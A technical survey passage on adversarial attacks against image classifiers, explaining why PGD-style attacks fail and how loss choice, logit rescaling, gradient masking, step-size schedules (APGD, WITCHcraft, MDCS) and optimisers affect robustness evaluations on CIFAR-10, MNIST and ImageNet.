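Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, ran this test on a defended CIFAR-10 model. They divided its logits by 1, 10, 100 and 1,000, and for each divisor attacked 1,000 test images using 100 iterations of PGD on the cross-entropy loss with a budget of 0.031. With the original logits, almost every entry of the gradient was zero and PGD was ineffective. Rescaling alone made PGD far more effective. The ballot example shows how this works, since dividing the first mark's logits by 10 raises the probability of the wrong class from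 3 × 10⁻⁴³ to about 6 × 10⁻⁵.

In *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks*, Yu, Xu and colleagues (2025) rescale the logits at every step of the attack. They divide the logits by the gap between the two highest and multiply by a factor t, chosen to make the main term of the gradient as large as possible. If t is too large, the probabilities of the wrong classes vanish, and if it is too small, the rescaled logits hardly respond to the pixels. With two classes, the best t is about 1.28. On the model from Croce and Hein's test, which classifies 81.30% of clean images correctly, PGD with ordinary cross-entropy left robust accuracy at 79.12%, while rescaling lowered it to 40.12%. AutoAttack lowered it to 39.77% with many times more iterations.

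In Yu and colleagues' ℓ∞ test, rescaling lowered robust accuracy by 0.6 to 3.2 points on the other CIFAR-10 models. They attribute the weakness of cross-entropy to rounding errors here too, but their comparison does not isolate that cause. With more than two classes, rescaling changes the relative weights of the wrong classes in the gradient, so it changes the direction of the steps as well as their numerical accuracy.

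### Losses that do not follow the decision

Even without rounding errors, cross-entropy can mislead an attack, because it depends only on the probability of the correct class, whereas the decision depends on whether another class has a higher probability. Suppose there are three classes and the first is correct. The probabilities (0.40, 0.30, 0.30) give a loss of 0.92 and a correct answer, while (0.45, 0.46, 0.09) give a loss of 0.80 and a wrong one. An attack that maximises cross-entropy would move from the wrong answer to the correct one.

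The margin loss, which comes from Carlini and Wagner's attack, follows the decision directly, as in the one-pixel example above:

CW(x, y) = (highest wrong logit) − z_y.

Croce and Hein proposed the difference-of-logits-ratio (DLR) loss, which divides the margin by the gap between the highest and third-highest of all the logits:

DLR(x, y) = [(highest wrong logit) − z_y] / (z₍₁₎ − z₍₃₎).

Take the logits (5, 3, 1, 0), with the correct class first. The margin loss is 3 − 5 = −2, and the DLR loss is −2 / (5 − 1) = −0.5. Multiplying or dividing the logits by 10 has the following effect:

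| Logits | 1 − p_y | Cross-entropy | Margin loss | DLR loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (5, 3, 1, 0) | 0.138 | 0.149 | −2 | −0.5 |
| (50, 30, 10, 0) | 2.1 × 10⁻⁹ | 2.1 × 10⁻⁹ | −20 | −0.5 |
| (0.5, 0.3, 0.1, 0) | 0.677 | 1.13 | −0.2 | −0.5 |

Only the DLR loss is unaffected by rescaling the logits. Rescaling changes the size of the margin loss but not the direction of its gradient, so sign steps stay the same unless the scale is extreme enough to cause rounding problems again.

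The DLR loss also has weaknesses. It needs at least three classes, so the ballot researchers had to drop the denominator, which turned it into the margin loss. It can also rise without progress towards a wrong answer. If the third logit in the example falls from 1 to 0, the DLR loss goes from −0.5 to −0.4 while the margin stays at −2. In *Indicators of Attack Failure*, Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2021) found a defence whose scores become nearly equal on unusual inputs, which makes the denominator extremely small. APGD left this model at 20% accuracy with the DLR loss and at 2% with cross-entropy.

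On average, the margin and DLR losses both produce stronger attacks than cross-entropy. Across 43 defended models, the best fixed-step version of PGD in Croce and Hein's tests left a mean robust accuracy of 54.84% with cross-entropy, 50.42% with the margin loss and 50.47% with the DLR loss. The differences can be much larger on individual models: one CIFAR-10 model kept 89.5% accuracy against APGD with cross-entropy but 0.5% with the DLR loss. The margin loss did up to 21 points worse than the DLR loss on a single model, and at most 5 points better.

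Even the margin loss can lead an attack the wrong way. Its gradient is the sum of a term that raises the best wrong logit and a term that lowers the correct one, and the attack can fail when these terms conflict and one is much larger. *Imbalanced Gradients* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2020) gives a one-dimensional example in which the image is at 0 and the budget is 2. Lowering the correct logit requires a move to the right, and this term dominates, so the attack goes to +2, where the model still classifies the image correctly. A successful attack has to go left, which raises the wrong logit.

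The attack in this example gets stuck at +2, a local maximum of the margin loss. The loss function causes the problem, since an attack that maximised only the wrong logit would not get stuck there. Ma and colleagues therefore start each run with only one of the margin loss's two terms, alternating between them across restarts, and then switch to the full loss. On 6 of 17 defences based on adversarial training, this lowered robust accuracy by more than 2 percentage points compared with the best single attack.

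Ma and colleagues measure the conflict using the pixels where the two terms have opposite signs. They group these pixels by which term is larger, add up the absolute gradient in each group, and divide the larger total by the smaller. Several defences had much higher ratios than an ordinary network or one with standard adversarial training. The ratio can reveal an imbalance, but they note that it cannot predict how far a score overstates robustness. They also warn that the usual tests for gradient masking do not detect the problem.

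### Gradient masking and logit pairing

Gradient masking is any property of a model that makes its gradients useless to an attack without removing the adversarial examples. Vanishing gradients are one form. Masking also occurs when the model includes an operation with no useful derivative, such as JPEG compression, when its outputs are partly random, or when its loss surface is so rugged that the slope at one point poorly predicts the surface a short distance away.

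Logit pairing is a well-documented case of a rugged loss surface. In *Adversarial Logit Pairing*, Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow (2018) trained classifiers to give similar logits to pairs of images. Adversarial logit pairing (ALP) pairs an image with its adversarial version, while clean logit pairing (CLP) pairs two unmodified images. They reported that ALP raised accuracy under PGD on ImageNet from 1.5% to 27.9%, and that CLP, which needs much less compute, was competitive with adversarial training on two datasets. A related method, logit squeezing (LSQ), penalises large logits.

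Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2018), in *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks*, retrained CLP and LSQ models and attacked them with PGD at different settings. They also used SPSA, a gradient-free attack that estimates the slope from the loss at randomly chosen nearby points. These are the robust accuracies on 1,000 MNIST images with a budget of 0.3:

| Training method | PGD, 40 steps of 0.01 | PGD, 200 steps of 0.196 | The same with 10,000 restarts | SPSA, one run |
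|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLP | 62.4% | 29.1% | 4.1% | 44.8% |
| LSQ | 70.6% | 39.0% | 5.0% | 54.1% |
| ALP, no adversarial training | 96.0% | 93.8% | 88.9% | 94.4% |
| Adversarial training | 95.2% | 92.7% | 88.0% | 92.9% |

The apparent robustness of CLP and LSQ almost disappeared, while the other two models lost only about 7 points. The pattern on CIFAR-10 was similar. With a budget of 16/255, the LSQ model's accuracy fell from 27.0% under ten PGD steps to 1.7% under 400 larger steps with 100 restarts. ALP was less robust on Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, where the accuracy of a model Kannan and colleagues released fell from 31.8% to 3.6%.

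Plots of the loss in random two-dimensional slices around an image showed many local maxima for the paired and squeezed models. Mosbach and colleagues also recorded the final loss of all 10,000 runs on single images. For some images, only a good starting point led to a loss above log 10, the level that guarantees a wrong answer. The failed runs were trapped in local maxima that the training method had created. Masking, a property of the model, and trapping, the outcome of a particular run, can therefore both explain the same failure.

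### Short runs and automatic indicators

An attack generally needs more iterations when the perturbation budget is larger or the steps are smaller, and the number often depends on the complexity of the dataset. According to Carlini and colleagues, attacks on CIFAR-10 or ImageNet with a budget of 8/255 and steps of 1/255 usually converge within 100 or 1,000 iterations. They also cite a case that required a million.

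Pintor and colleagues devised six indicators that a program can compute from an attack:

| The indicator fires if | Likely failure |
|---|---|
| the gradient is zero or its computation returns an error | rounding, or an operation with no derivative |
| the loss differs by 10% or more, on average, at 100 random points within an ℓ2 distance of 0.001 | randomness or a rugged surface |
| the last point is not adversarial but an earlier one was | the program returned the wrong point |
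| the last ten iterations contributed 1% or more of the total improvement in the best loss | too few iterations or a poor step size |
| the example fools a substitute model but not the real one | an attack that ignores part of the defence |
| the attack fails even with an unlimited budget | a bad local optimum |

They compute the first two indicators before the attack, on ten images, and turn to the last one if the attack still fails for no apparent reason. Fixing the failures revealed by the indicators overturned several published results, in tests on 100 images per model. One defence's robust accuracy fell from 95% to 1% when the attack used the logits instead of the softmax output. Another defence, which its designers had tested with ten PGD steps, fell from 48% to 0% with 100. A third fell from 67% to 9% when the attack averaged the gradient over noisy copies of the image, ran for more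 iterations, and returned the best point instead of the last.

The sixth indicator, which fires when an attack fails even with no budget limit, is the closest to a test for trapping. Without that limit an adversarial example certainly exists, so the failure proves that the attack can get stuck. The indicator fired on six models with strong published results, for between two and ten of the ten images checked, and Pintor and colleagues conclude that all six evaluations are unreliable. That warning is reasonable, but the failures do not show that the robust accuracies are too high, because there may be no adversarial example within 8/255 of the image.

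A gradient can also be non-zero but wrong, for instance when the attack approximates an operation that has no derivative. To check for this, *DRIFT* (2025) moves the image slightly in ten random directions and compares the measured change in the loss with the change the gradient predicts. For its own defence on ImageNet, the mismatch was mostly between 0.001 and 0.01. A mismatch this small rules out a badly wrong gradient, but a correct gradient can still lead to a poor local maximum.

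Some checks on attacks are weaker than they appear. *When Normalization Selects the Sign* (2026), a study of quantum attention models, requires that PGD succeed with a very large budget, that it reach at least the loss of SPSA and a higher loss than a random perturbation, and that the reported loss never fall as the budget grows. All 50 combinations of model and random seed passed, but each was tested on only one image. The last check cannot fail, because the reported loss carries forward the best perturbation from smaller budgets. In the separate PGD runs, the loss fell at some point in 5 of 40 distinct cases.

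### Telling the failures apart

To show that an attack is trapped in a local optimum, a researcher needs both an adversarial example within the budget, found by any method, and a run that has levelled off at a non-adversarial point even though its gradient works. *Auto-ART* (2026), a review of robustness testing, finds that no single procedure yet covers deterministic, random and multimodal systems together. For an ordinary image classifier, five checks can tell most of these failures apart.

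1. Plot the loss and the length of the gradient against the number of iterations. *Reinforcement Learning Disrupts Gradient-Based Adversarial Optimization* (2026) tracks the length in order to separate changes in the gradient's scale from changes in its direction. A length of exactly zero from the first step indicates a vanished gradient, and a best loss that is still climbing at the end indicates a short run. A flat curve shows only that this run has stopped improving. Durgule (2026), in *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, likewise concludes from experiments with PGD that such curves complement robust accuracy but do not measure robustness by themselves.

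2. Double the number of iterations and change nothing else. If the attack now breaks more images, the original run was too short. If it does not, more steps of the same kind are unlikely to help, but the attack may still be failing for another reason. A run with a zero gradient passes this check easily, since it stays where it is for twice as long.

3. Replace cross-entropy with the margin or DLR loss, keeping the starting points and the number of steps. New successes prove that the first score was too high. They do not reveal whether the cause was rounding or a loss that follows the decision badly, because the new loss can correct both. If nothing changes, masking is still possible, since all three losses depend on the same logits and an operation with no useful derivative inside the network affects them all.

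4. Go back to cross-entropy and divide the logits until the gap between the two highest is about 1. A large gain, together with exact zeros in the original gradient, points to rounding. In a two-class model rescaling cannot change the direction of the gradient, so any gain from sign steps must be numerical. With more classes a small gain is ambiguous, and no gain rules out only a problem of scale.

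5. Run a gradient-free attack and compare the results image by image. An image that only this attack breaks has an adversarial example that the gradient attack missed. Carlini and colleagues expect very few such images and treat worse overall performance by the gradient attack as strong evidence of masking, though a single case could be an ordinary trap. A gradient-free attack that finds nothing provides little reassurance. It may need more than 100,000 queries, it copes badly with randomised models, and a rugged surface can defeat it too, as SPSA's results on the LSQ model show.

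## How step size decides where the search ends

An attack with a working gradient and a suitable loss can still miss an adversarial example because its steps are too short or too long. Changing only the step size α can make an attack from the same starting point end at a different point.

### Three step sizes on one curve

The one-pixel example of a trapped attack is enough to show the effect. It has a non-adversarial peak at 0.4, a valley at −0.2 and adversarial examples from about −0.73 down to the edge of the budget at −1. Starting from 0, sign steps of three sizes behave as follows:

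| Step size | Perturbations visited | Highest loss | Adversarial example found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 0, 0.15, 0.30, 0.45, 0.30, 0.45, … | −0.13 | no |
| 0.7 | 0, 0.7, 0, 0.7, … | −0.30 | no |
| 2 | 0, 1, −1, −1, … | 0.30 | yes |

With steps of 0.15, the attack passes the peak and then alternates between 0.45 and 0.30 forever, because each step depends only on the current position. Steps of 0.7 jump over the peak and back. With a step of 2, clipping stops the first move at 1. The slope there points left, so the next step goes to −1, which is adversarial.

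From this starting point, the attack finds an adversarial example with any fixed step above 1.2 and fails with any shorter one. If α is 1 or less, the attack retraces its path after turning round, so it never gets to the left of 0. With a longer step, the attack stops at the edge at 1, so its step back is longer than its step out. To escape, it has to land to the left of the valley floor at −0.2, which is 1.2 from the edge.

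Long steps can also jump over adversarial perturbations. If the whole curve were 0.2 higher, perturbations between 0.28 and 0.55 would also be adversarial. The attack with steps of 0.15 would then succeed at 0.30, and the step of 2 would still succeed at −1, but steps of 0.7 would always jump over that range. Success therefore doesn't rise or fall steadily with step size.

In real networks, a long step can pass over adversarial examples that lie closer to the image. *SORA* (Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues, 2026) showed this in a network that had learned to resist single FGSM steps of a fixed size, such as 8/255, but had lost its resistance to PGD. The network's accuracy dropped sharply against FGSM steps of 2/255 but stayed unexpectedly high against steps of 6/255.

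A fixed step size is thus a compromise between crossing the box quickly and settling near the top of a peak. Moving a pixel from one end of its interval to the other takes at least 2ε/α steps. The attack that Mądry and colleagues used for training on MNIST, 40 steps of 0.01, can move a pixel by at most 0.4, but the interval is 0.6 wide. Shorter steps would make the crossing slower, but the attack would end closer to the top of whichever peak it climbs.

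### Why sign steps do not settle

In ordinary gradient ascent, each pixel moves in proportion to its derivative, so the search slows down as the loss flattens out near a smooth peak. A sign step has the same length everywhere. Tao, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *The Power of Decaying Steps*, make the difference explicit by writing sign(gᵢ) as gᵢ/|gᵢ|, where gᵢ is the derivative for pixel i. The update then reads

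xᵢ ← xᵢ + (α/|gᵢ|) · gᵢ.

The sign step is gradient ascent with a separate step size, α/|gᵢ|, for each pixel, and that step size grows without limit as the derivative gᵢ approaches zero. On a smooth peak where the derivative equals the remaining distance to the top, an α of 0.15 gives an equivalent step size of 1.5 at a distance of 0.1 and 15 at a distance of 0.01. The sign step therefore overshoots the top, whereas gradient ascent with a constant step size of 0.5 would halve the distance each time. Tao and colleagues plotted α/|gᵢ| for a randomly chosen pixel during an attack and found that it fluctuated with no visible decay.

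Overshooting does no harm to a pixel whose best value is at the end of its interval, because clipping puts it back there. Only pixels whose best value is inside the interval keep oscillating. Doldo, Everett and colleagues (2025) recorded such a case on a defended CIFAR-10 model in *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent*. The run ended up alternating between two perturbations, and the cosine similarity between the signs of successive gradients levelled off near 0.7. For vectors of +1s and −1s, this similarity is 1 minus twice the share of entries that differ, so about 15% of the pixel values were changing direction at every step while the other 85% stayed at the same limit.

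Doldo and colleagues found that when fixed-step PGD fails, it often ends in a cycle. Many cycles had length two, and cycles of four or more perturbations were much more common on CIFAR-10 and the similar 100-class CIFAR-100 than on ImageNet. They saw cycles only on the boundary of the box. These cycles can still resemble the one-pixel example, because a perturbation is on the boundary if even one pixel is at its limit, and the other pixels can still oscillate inside their intervals.

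Once a fixed-step run returns to an earlier perturbation, it will repeat the same moves forever. Doldo and colleagues use this to save computation. Their version of PGD stores a short fingerprint of each perturbation and stops attacking the image at the first match. This gives exactly the same robust accuracy as the full run, with up to 96% fewer iterations. However, cycles occur both on robust images and in trapped runs, so finding one does not show whether the image is robust.

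### Choosing one step size in advance

The best fixed step size depends on the norm. *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (2019) compares six step sizes between ε and ε/75 on MNIST and CIFAR-10 models. Each test used 150 iterations of PGD and kept the best of ten random starts. On average, ε/10 worked best for ℓ∞ budgets and ε/2 for ℓ1 budgets, which limit the sum of the absolute changes to all pixels. For ℓ2 budgets, ε/4 was best or close to best on every model.

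Step size rarely matters on undefended models. With a perturbation budget of ε = 4/255 and steps of ε/4, Doldo and colleagues needed a median of three iterations to fool an ordinary ImageNet network. A poor step size matters much more on defended models, where attacks on some images need thousands of iterations to succeed.

### How APGD sets its own step size

APGD, which Croce and Hein designed to remove this choice, starts with steps long enough to cross the whole box and shortens them when progress stalls. The user sets only the number of iterations, N. If xₖ is the current image and ηₖ the current step size, an iteration under an ℓ∞ budget is

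zₖ₊₁ = Π( xₖ + ηₖ · sign(∇ₓL(xₖ, y)) ),
xₖ₊₁ = Π( xₖ + 0.75 (zₖ₊₁ − xₖ) + 0.25 (xₖ − xₖ₋₁) ).

An ordinary PGD step would end at the point zₖ₊₁. APGD moves three quarters of the way there and adds a quarter of its previous move as momentum. The first iteration has no previous move, so it is a plain PGD step. The initial step size is 2ε, the full width of a pixel's interval.

APGD reconsiders the step size only at checkpoints. The first checkpoint comes after 22% of the iterations. Each gap after that is shorter than the previous one by 3% of N, down to a minimum of 6%. With N = 100, the checkpoints fall at iterations 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. At a checkpoint, APGD halves the step size if either of these conditions holds:

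1. Fewer than 75% of the steps since the previous checkpoint raised the loss.
2. The step size did not change at the previous checkpoint, and the best loss has not improved since then.

After halving the step size, APGD restarts from the point with the highest loss so far. The long first stretch gives it time to explore the box, and the later ones let it refine the best point. If APGD halves the step size at every opportunity, it falls to ε/64 by iteration 94.

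The 75% rule stops a two-point cycle because only half of its steps raise the loss. It would not stop a cycle of three small rises and one large fall, because exactly 75% of those steps raise the loss. The check on the best loss would stop that cycle, since revisiting the same points cannot improve the best loss.

On the one-pixel curve, APGD visits 0, 1, −0.25 and −1. Its first step, of size 2, ends at the edge, 1. From there, a PGD step would go to −1, so APGD moves to 1 + 0.75 × (−2) + 0.25 × 1 = −0.25. This is only 0.05 past the valley floor at −0.2, so the slope now points left and the next step reaches the adversarial example at −1. APGD does not guarantee that a long step will land on the side of a valley that leads to an adversarial example.

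### APGD against fixed steps

Croce and Hein first compared the loss that PGD with momentum and APGD reached on two defended CIFAR-10 models and two defended MNIST models. They ran PGD with momentum for 1,000 iterations at seven fixed step sizes from 2ε to ε/100, and APGD with budgets of 25 to 1,000 iterations. PGD levelled off at a lower loss at every step size, and APGD reached a higher average loss for every number of iterations. With a larger budget, APGD's loss climbed more slowly at first but ended higher, because its exploratory phase was longer.

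Their main comparison tested APGD against six versions of PGD on 43 defended models. The six versions used steps of ε/10, ε/4 or 2ε, each with and without momentum. Each attack had 100 iterations and five restarts. APGD equalled or beat the best of the six on 32 models with the cross-entropy loss, 37 with the margin loss and 35 with the DLR loss.

The PGD version that was most often strongest used momentum and steps of ε/4. Compared with that version, APGD lowered mean robust accuracy from 54.84% to 54.00% with cross-entropy and from 50.47% to 48.53% with the DLR loss. These gains are modest, and APGD with cross-entropy did not beat the best fixed-step version by more than 2 points on any model. But the best fixed-step version differed from model to model, and finding it took six times as much computation as a single attack.

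The table shows the robust accuracy of some of these models against PGD without momentum, with the cross-entropy loss. The last column shows their accuracy against AutoAttack, which combines APGD on two losses with two other attacks.

| Defence | PGD, ε/10 | PGD, ε/4 | PGD, 2ε | APGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial training, CIFAR-10 | 44.93% | 44.83% | 46.46% | 44.56% | 44.04% |
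| Standard adversarial training, ImageNet | 31.5% | 31.4% | 34.0% | 30.9% | 27.6% |
| "Free" adversarial training, CIFAR-10 | 44.45% | 45.60% | 48.83% | 43.30% | 41.47% |
| Feature scattering, CIFAR-10 | 67.38% | 66.79% | 57.31% | 62.03% | 36.64% |
| Adversarial interpolation, CIFAR-10 | 71.69% | 71.42% | 62.52% | 69.36% | 36.45% |
| Bilateral adversarial training, CIFAR-10 | 69.63% | 69.10% | 61.03% | 67.77% | 26.93% |

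In the top three rows, steps of 2ε are the worst choice and APGD is the strongest single attack. The bottom three rows show the reverse. Their models are among the 11 on which some version of PGD beat APGD with cross-entropy. PGD led by less than 0.1 points on five of the 11 and by 2.2 to 6.8 points on the other six, where the winner was always PGD without momentum at steps of 2ε.

Croce and Hein attribute these exceptions mainly to gradient masking. A step of 2ε moves every pixel with a non-zero derivative to one end of its interval, regardless of its previous value. The attack therefore moves between corners of the box, using the gradient at each corner to choose the next. Croce and Hein compare this to an informed random search. Sampling distant corners probably helps on a masked model, where the local gradient is a poor guide. APGD instead shortens its steps and concentrates on the area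 around a mediocre point.

A better step size does not make up for a poor loss function. On the feature-scattering model, increasing the step size from ε/4 to 2ε lowers robust accuracy by 9.5 points, but AutoAttack lowers it by another 20.7. Nearly all of that further drop comes from APGD, which lowers accuracy to 37.29% with a version of the DLR loss that aims at chosen wrong classes. Step size still matters after a change of loss. Against PGD with the DLR loss, a second model, trained with bilateral adversarial training, kept 61.40% accuracy at a step size of ε/10 and 38.23% at 2ε.

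Doldo and colleagues doubt that adaptive steps help much. They report that APGD often does no better than fixed-step PGD and sometimes does worse, and that on ImageNet a fixed step typically comes within 1 point of AutoAttack, the ensemble that RobustBench uses. The results above partly support this. On the two models with standard adversarial training, APGD gains half a point or less over the better short step. On the ImageNet model, however, the best PGD run is 3.8 points above AutoAttack, though each run had only 100 iterations. A sensible fixed step is nearly as good as APGD for a well-behaved model, but a researcher testing a new defence does not know in advance whether the model is well behaved.

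### Random step sizes

A cycle requires steps of equal length, so randomizing the lengths should break it. *WITCHcraft* (Chiang, Geiping and colleagues, 2019) does this by changing one line of PGD. At every iteration, it draws a separate step size for each pixel, uniformly between 0 and 2a, so the average step size is a.

Randomness helps this attack escape a local peak only if some of its steps are long enough to cross the valley. With a = 0.7, it would almost certainly escape from the peak in the one-pixel example. Steps could be as long as 1.4, and a single long step to the left would carry it over the valley, after which it would always move towards −1. With a = 0.15, it could never escape, because the longest possible step would be 0.3 and the valley floor is 0.6 from the peak.

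Chiang and colleagues tested the method on the adversarially trained networks of Mądry and colleagues, with budgets of 0.031 on CIFAR-10 and 0.3 on MNIST. These are the robust accuracies:

| Attack | CIFAR-10, 20 steps | CIFAR-10, 100 steps | MNIST, 100 steps | MNIST, 500 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 47.04% | 45.29% | 92.52% | 91.91% |
| WITCHcraft | 45.92% | 45.20% | 91.68% | 91.00% |

On MNIST, 100 steps of random size lowered accuracy more than 500 steps of fixed size. On CIFAR-10, 100 random-size steps matched ten restarts of 20-step PGD, which left 45.21% accuracy and used twice as many gradients. The random-size steps beat 100 fixed-size steps by only 0.09 percentage points. In Chiang and colleagues' plots of averages over eight runs, however, this advantage on CIFAR-10 grows with the number of steps, so its size in long runs is uncertain.

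Part of WITCHcraft's gain over PGD may come from a poorly chosen fixed step size in the baseline, since tuning the step size also improved PGD on CIFAR-10. In 40-step runs over a range of average step sizes, WITCHcraft did at least as well as PGD except when the steps were very small. On MNIST, WITCHcraft's worst result was better than PGD's best, so step-size tuning alone does not explain the difference.

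Chiang and colleagues believe that the random steps help the attack escape local optima. Their results are compatible with this, but they measured only final accuracy. An attack that climbs the same peak and lands closer to the top would produce a similar improvement.

### Steps that shrink over time

Another way to stop cycles, from optimisation theory, is to shorten the steps on a fixed schedule such as α/√t, where t is the iteration number. *Optimizing the Adversarial Perturbation with a Momentum-based Adaptive Matrix* (2025) uses this schedule in an attack based on AdaGrad, an optimiser that also scales each pixel's movement according to that pixel's past gradients.

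Shrinking the steps stops the oscillation, but the size of the early steps decides which peak the attack ends on. On the one-pixel curve, if the step size starts at 0.7, the attack moves from 0 to 0.70, 0.21, 0.61, 0.26 and so on, converging on the peak at 0.4, which is not adversarial. If the step size starts at 2, the attack moves to 1, then −0.41, then −1, where it succeeds.

Tao and colleagues' method, MDCS (monotonically decreasing coordinate-wise step sizes), shrinks the step size separately for each pixel. It builds on MI-FGSM, a version of I-FGSM that replaces the current gradient with a running sum m of past gradients and moves each pixel by α · sign(mᵢ). MDCS instead moves the pixel by α · dᵢ · mᵢ. The multiplier dᵢ starts at 1, drops to 1/|mᵢ| whenever that is lower than its current value, and never rises. If |mᵢ| grows to 2, dᵢ falls to ½ and the pixel moves by α. If |mᵢ| later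 shrinks to 0.5, dᵢ stays at ½ and the pixel moves by only α/4, whereas MI-FGSM would still move it by α.

Tao and colleagues prove that if α also decreases as 1/√t and the weight on past gradients decays, the average of the first T perturbations has a loss within O(1/√T) of the maximum. The proof assumes a concave loss, which has no separate, lower peaks, so the theorem doesn't apply to trapping. They argue that the assumption is mild because an adversarial example lies close to the image and has a higher loss. The one-pixel curve has both properties and still has two peaks. Moreover, their experiments used a constant α of two to four times ε/T.

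### Why falling transfer is not evidence of trapping

The experiments with MDCS mostly concern transfer. Tao and colleagues took 1,000 images from the NIPS2017 dataset, attacked a ResNet-50 network for ten iterations with a budget of 16/255, and then tried the results on other networks. These are the success rates:

| Attack | ResNet-50 (source) | VGG-16 | Inception-v3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| I-FGSM | 99.7% | 36.3% | 18.5% |
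| MI-FGSM | 100.0% | 59.4% | 36.3% |
| MI-FGSM with MDCS | 100.0% | 67.2% | 41.3% |

Tao and colleagues developed MDCS because attacks transferred less well the longer they ran. The success rate of I-FGSM against Inception-v3 was 37.1% with 2 iterations but 15.5% with 20. They took this to suggest that sign-based attacks are unstable and tend to overshoot or oscillate.

A trapped attack fails on the source model, but I-FGSM with ten iterations fooled that model on 99.7% of the images, so its transfer rate is not evidence that it was trapped. The transfer rate depends on the loss of a second model, whose gradient the attack never uses. A perturbation can keep raising the source model's loss by exploiting details peculiar to that model while becoming less harmful to the second. Tao and colleagues tracked both losses and describe this pattern as overfitting to the source model.

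The standard step size for I-FGSM is ε/T, where T is the number of iterations, so going from 2 iterations to 20 also shortens each step from ε/2 to ε/20. The loss of transfer could come from the shorter steps as much as from the extra iterations.

In *Understanding and Enhancing the Transferability of Adversarial Examples*, Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2018) varied step size and the number of iterations separately. They made targeted adversarial examples on groups of ImageNet models and tested them on two other models, with a perturbation budget of 20 on the 0–255 scale. Transfer was best with a step size of about 15, three quarters of the budget. More iterations made transfer worse with steps of 5 but improved it with large steps. As a possible explanation, they suggest that short steps lead to a solution that fits the source models too closely and that long steps prevent this.

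Taking more steps sometimes improves transfer. In untargeted attacks with a budget of 15, Wu and colleagues compared one step of 15 with five steps of 5 on 30 pairs of source and target models. The five steps transferred better in 22 pairs. The eight exceptions were all attacks from VGG networks on other types of network. The step size that transfers best can therefore differ from the one that finds the most adversarial examples on the source model, so the transfer rate is a poor basis for tuning an attack that has access to the gradient.

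### How the best step varies with the dataset

A step should end where the loss stops rising, and how soon that happens depends on how quickly the slope changes. Teymourian and colleagues turned this into a formula for adversarial training with single-step attacks. Let g be the gradient at the starting point and p = sign(g) the direction of the step. The initial slope in that direction is ‖g‖₁, the sum of the absolute derivatives. After a trial step of length α₀ the gradient is g′, and the slope in the same direction is ⟨p, g′⟩. The share of the slope that remains is

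v = ⟨p, g′⟩ / ‖g‖₁.

If the slope falls at a constant rate, as it does on a quadratic surface, it reaches zero at a distance of

α* = α₀ / (1 − v).

If half of the slope remains after the trial step, the peak is twice the trial step's length from the starting point, and if 90% remains, it is ten times that length. If v is 1 or more, the slope is not falling, so the search takes the longest permitted step instead of using the formula.

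SORA, their training method, applies this with α₀ = 0.02 and a maximum step of 2ε. At a budget of 8/255, the step is capped when v is above about 0.68. To avoid extra computation, SORA reuses gradients that training already computes and averages v over past batches of images. It then draws each pixel's step uniformly between 0 and α*, much as WITCHcraft does.

On CIFAR-10, α* stayed at the maximum for all but a few early batches. On PathMNIST, a set of medical images, it kept changing throughout training. Teymourian and colleagues cite finer textures and smaller distances between classes as reasons PathMNIST is harder. The budget was the same on both datasets, so the difference came from the loss surfaces the networks developed. SORA itself may have caused part of this difference, because the steps used in training also shape the surface. The formula covers only one step on a network that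 is still learning, so α* is not a recommended step size for running PGD on a finished model.

The choice of step size in training had a large effect on how well the networks resisted attack. On PathMNIST, the SORA network kept 45.56% accuracy against ten-step PGD. When Teymourian and colleagues removed only the step-size formula from the method, accuracy fell to 17.23%.

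## How the choice of optimiser changes the search

An optimiser is a rule for turning gradients into steps. Adversarial training needs one optimiser for the classifier's weights and one for the pixels of the adversarial examples, and the two can differ. In *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization*, for example, Qin, Martens and colleagues (2019) updated the weights of their CIFAR-10 networks by gradient descent with momentum but made the perturbations with Adam, which adjusts the step size separately for each pixel.

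Changing the optimiser that updates the pixels leaves the classifier and its adversarial examples unchanged. If the loss, the perturbation budget, the starting points and the number of gradients also stay the same, any change in the attack's success comes from the search. Training the weights with a different optimiser produces a different classifier with different adversarial examples, so an attack may then succeed more often for reasons unrelated to how well it searches.

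### Four update rules and one pair of gradients

Raw gradient ascent moves the image by α·g, where g is the current gradient, then projects it back into the budget. Each pixel moves in proportion to its derivative, so pixels with small derivatives barely move. This leaves part of an ℓ∞ budget unused, since that budget lets every pixel move by ε at once. Raw steps also become tiny whenever the gradient does, which can happen near a smooth peak or simply because the classifier is confident. The sign step avoids both problems by ignoring the size of each derivative, but it overshoots smooth peaks.

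MI-FGSM divides each gradient by its ℓ1 norm before adding it to the running sum m, so that all gradients carry the same weight:

m ← μm + g/‖g‖₁,
x ← Π( x + α · sign(m) ).

The decay factor μ is usually 1, so old gradients never fade.

Adam keeps two running averages for each pixel, one of the derivative and one of its square. With the usual settings, these are

m ← 0.9m + 0.1g,
v ← 0.999v + 0.001g².

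Both averages start at zero, so after t steps Adam corrects them by dividing m by 1 − 0.9ᵗ and v by 1 − 0.999ᵗ. It then moves the pixel by α · m/√v, using the corrected values.

Suppose that an image has two pixels and that the first two gradients of an attack are (3, 1) and (−1, 1). In a real attack the second gradient would depend on where the first step led, but keeping the pair fixed makes the rules easy to compare. These are the movements of the two pixels, in multiples of α:

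| Rule | First update | Second update | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw gradient | (3, 1) | (−1, 1) | (2, 2) |
| Sign step | (1, 1) | (−1, 1) | (0, 2) |
| MI-FGSM | (1, 1) | (1, 1) | (2, 2) |
| Adam | (1, 1) | (0.40, 1) | (1.40, 2) |

The second pixel has the same derivative both times, and every rule moves it steadily. The rules differ on the first pixel, whose derivative changes sign. The sign step takes the pixel back to where it started. In MI-FGSM, the scaled gradients are (0.75, 0.25) and (−0.5, 0.5), so the sum for the first pixel is still positive, at 0.25, and the pixel keeps moving in the same direction. In Adam, the corrected averages for that pixel are 0.895 for the derivative and 5.00 for its square, which gives a smaller step of 0.895/√5.00 = 0.40, also in the same direction.

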